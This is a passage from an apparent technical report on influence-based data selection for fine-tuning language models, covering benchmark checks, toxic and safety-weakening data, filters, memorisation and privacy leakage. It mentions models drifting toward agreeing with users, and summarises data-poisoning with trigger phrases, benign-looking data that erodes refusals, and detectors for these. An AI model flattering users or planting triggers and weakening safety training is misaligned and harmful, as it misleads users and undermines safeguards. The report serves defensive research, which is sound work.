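A developer can start by testing the model on a second benchmark of the same skill. If GSM8K guided the data selection, the model should also improve on MathQA, another set of maths problems. But results on the two tests may differ for reasons unrelated to maths. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA differed when the models were tested directly, but agreed much more after every model had adapted to each task. It would therefore be fairer to give the models trained on targeted and random data the same short practice on MathQA before comparing them.

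**Changing the format or wording** keeps the skill and the content the same. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions. The usual procedure for these benchmarks doesn't list the options and instead checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Under this procedure, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the researchers listed the options as in MMLU, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. The questions were the same, so the lead probably came from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than memorised answers. A developer whose target set is multiple-choice could do the reverse by removing the options and asking for a free answer. Rewording the questions would help detect memorisation.

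Testing a model on **unrelated tasks** shows what it has lost. Humane and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on worked maths problems, using influence scores to remove unhelpful ones. With their best subset, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 59.6% to 81.1%, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 29.7% to 16.5%. GPQA accuracy was 15.1% when examples were removed at random and 12.0% when all were kept, so the maths training caused the drop and selection slightly reduced it. GPQA questions have four options, so 16.5% is below the 25% expected from guessing. The model may have stopped giving answers in the expected form, which would be easier to fix than lost knowledge. A Qwen model already specialised in maths improved slightly on GPQA after the same kind of training. Each result comes from a single run, but the contrast suggests that developers should test each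 model separately for losses.

Each of these tests needs **random and no-training baselines**: models trained on several random subsets of the same size from the same pool, and the original model. Influence scores often favour short answers, so it would also help to include random subsets whose answers match the selected subset's in length. If LESS beats ordinary random subsets on TyDiQA but not the length-matched ones, its advantage comes from answer length.

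## Toxic and safety-weakening examples, and the filters against them

A selected subset can pass accuracy tests and still teach a model to insult people or help with dangerous requests, because ordinary benchmarks don't measure either behaviour. This can happen in three ways. The target set may contain toxic text, so the method favours similar text in the pool. The target set may be clean, but its best matches in the pool may mix useful content with insults or slurs. Finally, the selected examples may look harmless but weaken the safety training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.

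### Toxic text in the target set

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested in *DATE-LM* what happens when a target set contains unsafe material. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe exchanges into 10,000 ordinary chatbot conversations, then ranked the mixture against a target set of other unsafe exchanges from the same sources.

They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This is roughly what you get by going down the ranking, noting at each unsafe example what share of the examples so far were unsafe, and averaging those shares. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one would give about 0.01 here. LESS reached 0.63 to 0.70, depending on the model, so training on its top-ranked examples would mean training largely on unsafe exchanges.

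This is direct evidence from instruction data that an unsafe target set selects unsafe examples. The signal is much stronger than in the experiment by Lin and colleagues described earlier, probably because the target set and the hidden examples came from the same sources. But every target example was unsafe, whereas a real target set is more likely to contain one or two offensive examples by accident. The share of the subset that would be selected because of those examples depends on the selection rule, and none of these studies measured it.

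### Useful examples that contain toxic text

Each example in the pool gets a single influence score, even if its content is mixed. For instance, a forum reply might clearly explain a programming error and then mock the person who made it. If the target set is about programming, most of the reply's tokens help the model with the target task, so the reply may score highly, and training on it also teaches the model the mockery.

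None of the studies discussed here measured how much toxic text enters through influence scores in this way. The nearest evidence comes from *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025), which used about 100,000 pairs of chatbot responses, each with one response that people preferred and one they rejected. A toxicity classifier scored 5.7% of the preferred responses above 0.5, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones, so choosing the preferred response reduced the toxic text but left much of it in.

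The researchers trained four models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first learned to reproduce the preferred responses, the same procedure as instruction tuning. They then learned from the comparisons through PPO or DPO, algorithms that make preferred responses more likely. The table gives the average change over both stages.

| Behaviour | Test | Change | Stage mainly responsible |
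|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of a provocative text | Negligible | Unclear |
| Stereotyping | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | Up 150% | Preferred responses |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | Down 25% | Preferred responses |
| Privacy | Revealing details the user asked it to keep private | Up 12% | Comparisons |
| Ethics | Recognising that an action is wrong | 31% better | Both |

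Toxicity rose slightly when the models learned from the preferred responses and fell again when they learned from comparisons. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to toxic text in those preferred responses, but both changes were probably within the margin of error.

Agreement with stereotypes rose much more, from below 40% to above 80%. The researchers suggest that the models learned to agree with users in general, so the increase may not reflect stereotypes in the data. A model that agrees with every statement would fail this test. Adding statements that contradict the stereotypes to the test would separate the two explanations. A developer who had checked only for toxicity would have missed the changes in stereotyping, truthfulness and privacy.

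### Harmless-looking examples that weaken safety training

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found that some small selections of harmless-looking examples weaken a model's safety training much more than random selections do.

Later work shows that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a chosen dataset) can also weaken a model's safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two general instruction datasets, leaving out any questions about safety. After each of five passes over the data, they gave each model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. The share fulfilled rose substantially for both models on both datasets. Dolly is especially relevant because LESS drew heavily on it in the TyDiQA experiment.

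The random seed also affected the results. In the most extreme case, after four passes over Dolly, Llama models that differed only in their seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. A developer who trains one model on a selected subset and another on a random subset could therefore see a difference of several percentage points due to the seed alone.

To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B had written itself. Training the model on its own answers did much less damage, and a single pass over the Dolly version made the model safer. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the new content of the answers rather than from training itself. This conclusion is less certain because the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to versions that are not, which would have had less safety training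 to lose.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports a similar loss of safety in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on maths problems, sentiment classification or code, and a larger loss when the data also included harmful examples. *SafeTune* (2026) summarises research suggesting that safety depends on a small set of directions in the model's parameters. Updates for unrelated tasks can overwrite these directions, which could explain the loss. The paper also cites evidence that updates for safety and for ability are hard to separate, so protecting those directions may not be enough.

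*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples can pass toxicity filters entirely, so these filters offer little help. The fine-tuning experiments used whole datasets or random parts of them, so they don't show whether choosing data by influence for an ordinary target, such as maths or reading, makes the loss of safety larger or smaller. A simple way to find out would be to run the same safety tests on models trained on LESS subsets and on random subsets of equal size, with several seeds each.

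### Using influence to find harmful data

A developer can also build a target set of unsafe examples, rank the training data against it and remove the highest-scoring examples. Researchers have tried this on several kinds of data, with very different results.

#### Unsafe exchanges among ordinary conversations

In the first version of the test by Jiao and colleagues, the ordinary conversations had little in common with the unsafe exchanges. A harder version added refusals, in which a user makes an unsafe request and the chatbot replies safely. Developers often include such examples to make a model safer, so a good detector should not flag them. The table compares the average AUPRC over the test datasets for influence methods and for classifiers, which are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

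| Method | Without added refusals | With added refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Hidden-state similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| LESS, Pythia-1B | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Gradient inner product, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Adding refusals hardly affected the classifiers but greatly reduced the scores of the influence methods and of hidden-state similarity. These methods often ranked refusals alongside the unsafe exchanges, and Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the similar style of the two kinds of example. Still, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retraining made the model safer.

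Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, tried to improve the target set. They noticed that a long harmful response consists mostly of neutral words, whose gradients outweigh those of the harmful part. They had Llama Guard flag fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, checked these by hand and used the confirmed ones as the target set instead of the model's harmful outputs. They then ranked the training data with a method much like LESS.

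The researchers first hid 97 unsafe exchanges from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, among about 41,800 examples that also included refusals. Influence with Llama-3-8B reached an AUPRC of 0.52, compared with 0.45 for the classifier WildGuard and 0.30 for the classifier Llama Guard. In a second test, with 65 unsafe exchanges from XSTest-Response, WildGuard (0.86) and Llama Guard (0.83) did better than influence (0.74). The researchers explain that the harm in XSTest-Response is more explicit and closer to the classifiers' training data.

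The comparison favours the influence method because only it benefited from human checking. The confirmed examples also came from the training data, so some of the method's top choices may have been examples that people had already found.

Pan and colleagues next removed the 100 examples each method ranked highest and retrained the model. The table shows the resulting attack success rate, which is the share of unsafe test requests that got an unsafe response.

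| Examples removed | Llama-3-8B, ToxicChat | Llama-3-8B, XSTest | Gemma-2-9B, ToxicChat | Gemma-2-9B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Top 100 by WildGuard | 90% | 15% | 80% | 20% |
| Top 100 by Llama Guard | 90% | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Top 100 by influence | 87% | 5% | 67% | 15% |
| All added examples, including refusals | 67% | 0% | 83% | 70% |

Removing examples by influence gave the safest model of the three methods each time. However, the tests used only 30 requests for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest, so the difference between 87% and 90% on ToxicChat is one request, and the difference between 5% and 15% on XSTest is two.

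The same paper tests gender bias, for which most safety classifiers have no category. The researchers added 150 biased examples to 10,000 short biographies labelled with occupations, and used 50 biased model answers as the target set. They measured bias as the gap between how often the model correctly identified male and female physicians. With Llama-3-8B, 61 of the top 100 examples were biased. Removing the top 100 reduced the gap only from 16 to 14 percentage points, while the gap was 4 points when the model was trained without any of the biased examples. With Gemma-2-9B, removing the top 100 reduced the gap from 8 points to 2, the same as training without the biased examples. For both models, the top 100 included fewer than half of the 150 biased examples.

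#### Toxic text scattered through web pages

Influence-based filtering did much worse on ordinary web text. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web pages. They used influence functions with approximate second derivatives to rank the pages by how much each encouraged toxic text, then removed the highest-ranked pages and retrained the model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but also made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

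One reason is that a page's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Suppose a page has 10 abusive tokens that score 5 each and 190 neutral tokens that score −0.2 each. Its total is 50 − 38 = 12. A harmless page of 200 tokens that score 0.1 each totals 20, so it ranks above the abusive page.

The researchers' remedy works on tokens instead of pages:

1. For each token, subtract its influence on non-toxic text from its influence on toxic text. This lowers the scores of common words and punctuation that help with both.
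2. Treat the highest-scoring 1% of tokens as toxic, and rank pages by how many they contain and how high those tokens score.
3. Work down the ranking, marking the toxic tokens and their immediate neighbours, until 2% of all tokens are marked.
4. Train on all the pages, but penalise the model for predicting the marked tokens.

If p is the probability that the model assigns to a token, the new loss is

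−(sum of log p over ordinary tokens) + λ × (sum of log p over marked tokens)

with λ set to 1. The first part falls when the model predicts ordinary tokens well, and the second falls when it gives marked tokens a low probability. The penalty is important because toxic text always remains after filtering, and the model can still learn from it.

The table shows results for Pythia-1B. The model generated 25 continuations for each prompt, and the Detoxify classifier scored each from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

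| Training method | Average score of the worst continuation | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 0.585 | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Pages with banned words replaced | 0.458 | 44.8% | 18.5 |
| Pages flagged by Detoxify replaced | 0.375 | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| Token penalty | 0.118 | 6.5% | 22.2 |

The penalty reduced toxicity far more than either filter but made the model noticeably less fluent. Applying it during further training of a finished model avoided most of that loss of fluency. The average worst toxicity score fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, while perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

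Coalson and colleagues also used Detoxify to choose the toxic reference texts, which could favour the method. But when they graded Pythia-1B with a different classifier, designed to detect subtler toxicity such as stereotyping, the method still reduced the average worst score from 0.548 to 0.245, while filtering with Detoxify reduced it to 0.404. The experiments used very small models and web pages rather than instructions, so the method still needs testing in instruction tuning.

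#### Deliberately poisoned instructions

An attacker may add examples that teach a model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) imitated such an attack by inserting the same name into 1,000 of 50,000 instruction examples and labelling them all as positive. A small model trained on the data then labelled more of the texts containing that name as positive.

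To find the poisoned examples without knowing the name, Li computed each training example's influence twice, the second time after reversing the sentiment of the text. Influence should normally change sign, so the method flags examples with a strong influence that keeps the same sign. It flagged 653 examples, of which only 23 were poisoned, compared with about 13 expected in a random selection of the same size.

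Even so, removing all 653 returned the model's behaviour close to that of a model trained on clean data, although about 977 poisoned examples remained. The 23 poisoned examples among those removed may have caused most of the harm, or removing the other influential examples may have changed the result. Retraining after removing 653 random examples would help to settle this.

#### Measuring the effect on safety

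A further option is to score examples by their effect on the model's refusals. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, give the model a harmful request and look at the first word of its reply. "I" often begins a refusal, while "Sure" suggests that the model will comply. The safety margin S is the model's score for "I" minus its score for "Sure". By the same first-order reasoning as for the loss, a training step on example x lowers the margin by about

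η g(x) · ∇S

where η is the learning rate and ∇S is the gradient of the margin. Because the formula measures what the example does to the model, an example can score highly without containing anything offensive.

The developer first trains on all the data and tests the model's safety. If the model passes, no filtering is necessary. If it fails, the developer scores the examples, removes those with the highest scores and retrains, repeating as needed. In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mix of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The table shows attack success rates. The "identity-shift" examples in the last column have no openly harmful content.

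| Protection | Explicitly harmful answers | Milder toxic dialogues | Identity-shift examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Adding safety examples | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Llama Guard worked well against explicitly harmful examples but poorly against the identity-shift examples, while GradShield worked against both. GradShield was less reliable when most of the data was harmful. When harmful examples made up 90% of the data, the attack success rate was still 25% after two rounds of filtering. GradShield also relies on an accurate safety test, and the researchers exclude attacks designed to evade such a test. Since *SafeTune* warns that any single safety benchmark is an unreliable summary, a developer should use several.

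### Why the detection results differ

The amount and spread of harmful material explain much of the difference. Each chatbot experiment used fewer than 100 unsafe examples from a single source, so removing 30 to 100 well-chosen examples could eliminate much of the problem. Toxic language on the web takes many forms and appears in small amounts on many pages, so no short list of pages accounts for it, and removing thousands of pages also removes a lot of useful text. A real instruction pool probably lies between these extremes, with some openly toxic collections and some scattered insults.

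Results also depend on what else is in the data. A refusal to an unsafe request shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with a harmful answer to one, so both look relevant to a target set of unsafe exchanges. Subtracting the influence on safe examples, as Coalson and colleagues do for web text, might help separate them. GradShield's safety margin should also help, because refusals and harmful answers move it in opposite directions, although its main experiments did not add refusals to the data.

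Jiao and colleagues found that comparing gradients by cosine similarity consistently worked better than methods based on inner products, including the kind of influence function that failed on web pages. With added refusals, those influence functions scored 0.31 to 0.33 on the two smaller models, while LESS scored 0.48 to 0.52.

The studies use different definitions of success. Removing the examples that Li flagged repaired the model, although few of them were poisoned. Pan and colleagues removed the top 100 biographies, most of which were biased, but one model remained almost as biased as before. A developer who wants a safer model should therefore judge a detector by retraining and testing the model, and treat the list of flagged examples as a starting point.

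### Toxicity classifiers and their errors

Classifiers are simpler to use because they need neither a target set nor gradients. The developer scores each text, usually from 0 to 1, and removes those above a threshold. The meaning of the score depends on the classifier's definition of toxicity and on how people labelled its training data.

The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it, 29 of which used it to filter training data. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Its labelling instructions allowed annotators to mark a comment as toxic if it met either part of the definition. Neither the definition nor the instructions cover everything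 a developer might want to exclude. For instance, a polite and accurate explanation of how to make a weapon isn't rude and might not drive anyone away.

#### Choosing a threshold

A Perspective score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of people would find the text toxic, or that a text with that score in a given pool is 70% likely to be toxic. Jigsaw adjusted the scores using data that was half toxic, a higher share than in any realistic instruction pool. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often chose thresholds ad hoc and did not report them.

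The share of flagged examples that are actually toxic depends on how common toxic text is in the pool. To take invented numbers, suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic examples and 5% of harmless ones. In a test set that is half toxic, about 95% of flagged examples are toxic. In a pool of 270,000 examples that is 1% toxic, the same classifier flags 2,430 toxic examples and 13,365 harmless ones, so only about 15% of flagged examples are toxic. Raising the threshold would flag fewer harmless examples but miss more toxic ones.

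According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult at the end of a long response would not affect the score.

#### Dialects, identity terms and missed abuse

The filters wrongly flag some kinds of text more often than others. In one of Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" got a high toxicity score only because it named an identity. Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies showing that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and slurs that a group has reclaimed. It also tends to flag replies that oppose hate speech, but misses hate that relies on implication or background knowledge.

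Errors also differ between languages. Perspective scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Using a single threshold for a multilingual pool would therefore keep abuse in one language and remove it in another.

These errors carry over to the trained model. When a filter removes harmless text in a dialect, it changes each group's share of the data and gives the model less chance to learn that dialect. If the developer then grades the model with the same classifier, the test won't reveal the loss, because the classifier treats the missing text as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating a model with a tool that is independent of the one that filtered its data.

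#### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. After that, researchers will not be able to score new text with it or repeat earlier measurements, including the toxicity scores that Li and colleagues reported. Repeating them was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, 49% fewer were labelled toxic. To preserve some basis for comparison, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

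The alternatives also have problems. Detoxify is open and free, but it was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, covers only seven languages and scores profanity as toxic regardless of intent. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service under the same name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let developers define harm in the prompt, which is more flexible but makes results depend on the wording. For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend classifiers with public parameters and clearly recorded versions, along with human labels where possible.

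### Filtering the target set, the pool or the subset

None of these studies compares the three places where a developer could apply a filter, but the size of each collection and the order of the steps suggest how filtering would differ between them.

The target set takes the least work to check. In the experiments described earlier, it often had between 9 and 285 examples, which one person can read in a day. Reading also avoids the mistakes classifiers make with dialect and identity terms. Those mistakes would be especially harmful here, because removing the only example in a dialect could change thousands of selections. But even with a clean target set, the method can still select pool examples that are useful but contain toxic text, or examples that weaken safety training.

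Filtering the pool deals with toxic text before selection, and a developer can reuse the filtered pool for any target set. With the hypothetical classifier above, however, the developer would have to score 270,000 examples and discard 15,795, most of them harmless. The discarded examples would be far too many to review by hand for a single project.

The selected subset is much smaller. If selection doesn't favour toxic text, a subset of 13,500 examples would contain about 135 toxic ones. The classifier would flag roughly 790 examples, and a reviewer could read them and restore the harmless ones. The classifier would miss about 13 toxic examples, or about 40 if selection tripled the share of toxic text.

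When a selection rule takes the top scorers, filtering the ranking can give the same result as filtering the whole pool. The developer can work down the ranking, skip flagged examples and stop once the subset is full, which here would mean checking a little over 14,000 examples instead of the whole pool. The results differ if filtering the pool changes the warm-up data, because the scores then change too. They also differ for rules such as BIDS and QSGS, in which each choice depends on earlier ones, so the developer would have to apply the filter during selection.

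A content filter in any of these places would still miss harmless-looking examples that weaken safety training. To catch those, a developer has to test the trained model on unsafe requests and compare it with the model before training. If the trained model is less safe, the developer can then use a method such as GradShield to look for the examples responsible.

### Reasons to keep some toxic text

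A model that moderates a forum needs to learn to recognise insults from correctly labelled examples. In the LESS experiments, the simpler methods that Xia and colleagues tested returned examples of this kind from the pool, for hate speech detection in Bengali. A filter that scores the whole example for toxicity would remove them, even though the response is only a label.

Refusals present the same difficulty. Since the loss covers only the response, an example with a toxic request and a safe reply trains the model to produce the reply, not the request. Pan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such examples make models safer, and their own results partly agree. In the XSTest experiment, Gemma-2-9B gave unsafe responses to 70% of requests when trained without the added examples, and to 15% when the training data included the refusals and the few unsafe exchanges left after filtering by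 influence. But Llama-3-8B showed no such benefit. In the ToxicChat experiment, it gave unsafe responses to 67% of requests without the added examples and to 87% after filtering by influence. Neither result is conclusive, because the experiments used only 20 or 30 test requests.

In experiments by Hu and colleagues, adding safety examples reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 8% with the identity-shift data, but only from 98% to 93% with explicitly harmful answers. These results suggest that safe replies to toxic requests are worth keeping, but that they don't make it safe to leave harmful responses in the data.

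A sensible filter would score the request and the response separately. It could remove examples with a toxic response, keep those with a toxic request and a safe response, and send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Quotations would still need care, since a response that explains why a slur is offensive may have to include the slur.

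## Personal data in the pool and in the target set

A toxicity filter would let through a polite reply that contains a patient's name and date of birth. If the method selects such a record from the pool, the model may memorise it, which means retaining the text closely enough to reproduce it or to reveal that it was in the training data. Personal details in the target set are also at risk, even though the developer never trains the final model on them, because they affect which pool examples the method selects.

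### How selection could favour personal records

A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters might use ten real letters as the target set, each with the patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis. The loss is computed on the response, here the letter, so part of the target gradient comes from writing names and dates in the format of a medical record. Pool examples whose responses contain similar details should have similar gradients and therefore high scores. In the same way, a target set of legal letters or customer-support chats could raise the scores of examples that contain names, addresses and account numbers.

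None of the studies discussed here measured this effect. The closest hint is the Bengali question described earlier, for which LESS selected an English example that also had a year as its answer. If LESS often matches answers by type, it might select pool examples answered with phone numbers when a target example is answered with one.

Selection keeps most of the pool out of the final training run. Suppose 1% of a pool of 270,000 examples, or 2,700, contain personal details. A random 5% of the pool would include about 135 of them. If selection made them five times as common in a subset of the same size, the subset would include 675, a quarter of the number in the whole pool. Selection may therefore expose more people than random choice, but not more than training on everything.

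Leaving out other people's records doesn't reduce the risk to the people whose records are selected, and may increase it, because a developer can make more passes over a smaller dataset. Duplicates add to the risk because LESS ranks all copies of a record equally. A redundancy penalty like the one in QSGS would keep most copies out, but it may favour unusual records. A model may have to memorise an unusual record, such as one person's rare case history, because general patterns may not be enough to predict it.

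Even the records that LESS rejects leave traces, because some of them are in the warm-up data and all of them have stored gradients.

### What fine-tuned models memorise

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested how often a private detail must appear in the training data before a model can reproduce it. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 fine-tuning examples, some once and others up to 50 times. After three passes over the data, they gave each model the text that preceded a detail and checked whether the detail appeared in the output.

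Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 16% of the details that appeared five times in the data, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared twenty times. Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none at ten copies but 62% at fifty. Some details might be easier to memorise, so the researchers also trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 details at each frequency. On average it reproduced none of them with one copy, 36% with five and 90% with ten.

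Other kinds of training may produce lower rates, because much of the data here taught the models to return personal details, and each added response was only an email address or phone number. But a target set of support chats could favour such examples.

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied a different case, in which names appear in the input but aren't needed in the output. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter. The original model completed 25 names correctly, 15 of them distinct. Fine-tuned models completed 46 on average, including repeats, but the number varied widely between training runs. One run completed 91 names, but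 only 15 of those were distinct.

Repetition mattered less in this experiment, where the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers used a learning rate about ten times higher. Szep and colleagues suggest that a detail's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency. If so, influence-based selection deserves particular scrutiny, because it chooses examples for their usefulness.

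Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, studied when models memorise their fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples at a time, from datasets that included FLAN V2, a large part of the LESS pool. They counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced 20 tokens exactly when given the 12 to 20 tokens before them. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few passes over the data, often before task performance peaked, so a developer who keeps the best-scoring version of a model may keep one that has memorised a good deal. Partial copying of short phrases rose before exact copying did, and stopping training when this partial copying reached a set level reduced memorisation with little loss of performance.

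#### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in a dataset. It can work even if the model never reproduces the record, as long as the model's output differs from its output on similar records, for example by giving an unusually low loss. Revealing membership can be harmful by itself. If a dataset covers only patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in it reveals their diagnosis.

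In *SOFT*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran ten such tests on fine-tuned versions of Pythia-6.9B. Most had an AUC above 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers found significant leakage even after a single pass over the data. Such tests usually fail on pretraining data, which a model typically sees only once among a vast amount of other text.

The training method can greatly affect how much training data a model leaks. According to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), a test detected 82.6% of training records after researchers updated all of GPT-2's parameters, but only 1.5% after they used LoRA on the same data. LESS uses LoRA for its warm-up run, and a developer can use it for the final training too. But LoRA doesn't always prevent leaks, since two of the models that Noor and colleagues trained with it still reproduced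 most of the details that appeared ten times.

Membership scores only weakly predict which details a model will reproduce. When Noor and colleagues used them for this purpose, the AUC was between 0.54 and 0.69. A developer who wants to know whether private details will appear in a model's output has to test for that directly.

These studies don't compare subsets selected by influence with random ones. Researchers could make that comparison by planting invented personal details in a pool, selecting subsets of equal size with LESS and at random, training a model on each, and counting how many of the details each model reproduces.

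### Leaks from the target set

A hospital might try to protect its patients by training only on public data and using private records only to select it. In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects the private records. They selected images from a public pool of 12.8 million captioned pictures, using target sets from six collections that included medical and satellite images. They then tried to identify which images had been in the target set. Their tests assume an observer who knows the pool, the selection method and a list of records that might have been in the target set.

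The study covers two selection methods. The nearest-neighbour method scores each pool image by its similarity to the closest target image. TRAK compares gradients and averages the results over the target set, which makes it more like LESS.

The researchers looked for leaks at three stages:

| What the observer sees | Result for the nearest-neighbour method |
|---|---|
| All the scores | Identified 98.4% of the images in a 1,000-image target set |
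| Only the selected subset | Identified every target image that had affected the scores |
| Only the final model | Identified up to 21.4% of the images in a 100-image target set |

The percentages are for a test that wrongly flags 1% of the images outside the target set, so guessing would also identify 1%.

Scores reveal so much because each pool image's score depends only on the target image closest to it. Target images that aren't the closest match for any pool image don't affect the scores. Their share of the target set ranged from 34% in one collection to 98% in a collection of medical images.

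The final model is harder to test because the observer has to place specially marked images in the pool beforehand, which is possible when a developer collects the pool from the open web. The evidence is also less direct because the researchers did not train a new model for each test. After confirming that a trained model picks up the marks, they counted a mark as detectable whenever the method selected the marked image.

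Removing the most exposed 5% of target images made other images the closest matches for the pool, and more than 80% of the target images became more exposed.

#### Why small target sets are more exposed

With TRAK, each target record contributes a fraction of every score, which is a fifth in a set of five records and a thousandth in a set of 1,000. In the larger set, adding or removing one record therefore rarely changes which pool examples the method selects. The tests on final models fit this pattern. TRAK leaked even more than the nearest-neighbour method when target sets were small, but its leakage fell steeply as the sets grew.

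Averaging offers less protection if the scores become known. Each record affects any one score only slightly, but an observer can combine millions of scores. In the main comparison, tests on TRAK scores did little better than chance, but in an appendix, a test designed for averaged scores reached an AUC of about 0.94 with a target set of roughly 25,000 images. Leakage from TRAK scores dropped when the researchers compressed each gradient to fewer than about 1,000 to 2,000 numbers, but LESS keeps 8,192.

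The target sets in LESS are far smaller. Xia and colleagues averaged gradients only within each subtask, so a single example made up the whole average in TyDiQA, a third of it in BBH and a fifth in MMLU. With one example per subtask, taking the highest score across subtasks amounts to the nearest-neighbour rule, using gradients instead of image features.

TyDiQA is public, so a leak would reveal nothing secret. The risk arises when a developer uses a similar number of private records instead. The amount that would leak is unknown, because Wahdany and colleagues tested other selection methods and used images rather than text.

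When a method does its warm-up on the target set, the saved states come directly from the target records and need the same protection as those records. This applies to TACS too, although it limits how much its warm-up model can memorise.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a result. Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, give the standard definition. A procedure satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

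Pr(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result from D′ is in S) + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, such as 0.00001, and ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0, the record has essentially no effect. If ε is 1, including the record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. This factor rises to 148 when ε is 5 and about 22,000 when ε is 10. The formal guarantee is therefore very weak for large values of ε, though they may still protect against known attacks.

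#### In training

To train a model this way, a developer changes each training step:

1. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
2. Shorten any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no example can have a large effect.
3. Add the gradients together with random noise, and update the model with the result.

When Noor and colleagues shortened the gradients and added noise, with an ε of 5, none of their four models reproduced any of the private details, even those that appeared 50 times. This is better than the differential privacy guarantee requires, because the guarantee covers a single training example and weakens with every copy. Shortening the gradients without adding noise did not reliably protect the details. At 50 copies, Gemma-3-1B reproduced 83% of them with shortened gradients and 62% with ordinary training.

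The protection greatly reduced accuracy. The table shows accuracy on two tasks from the training data, sorting news by topic and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The second task has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | News, ordinary | News, private | Sentences, ordinary | Sentences, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 78% | 79% | 47% |
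| Gemma-2-2B | 90% | 83% | 87% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 90% | 75% | 75% | 58% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 89% | 48% | 54% | 32% |

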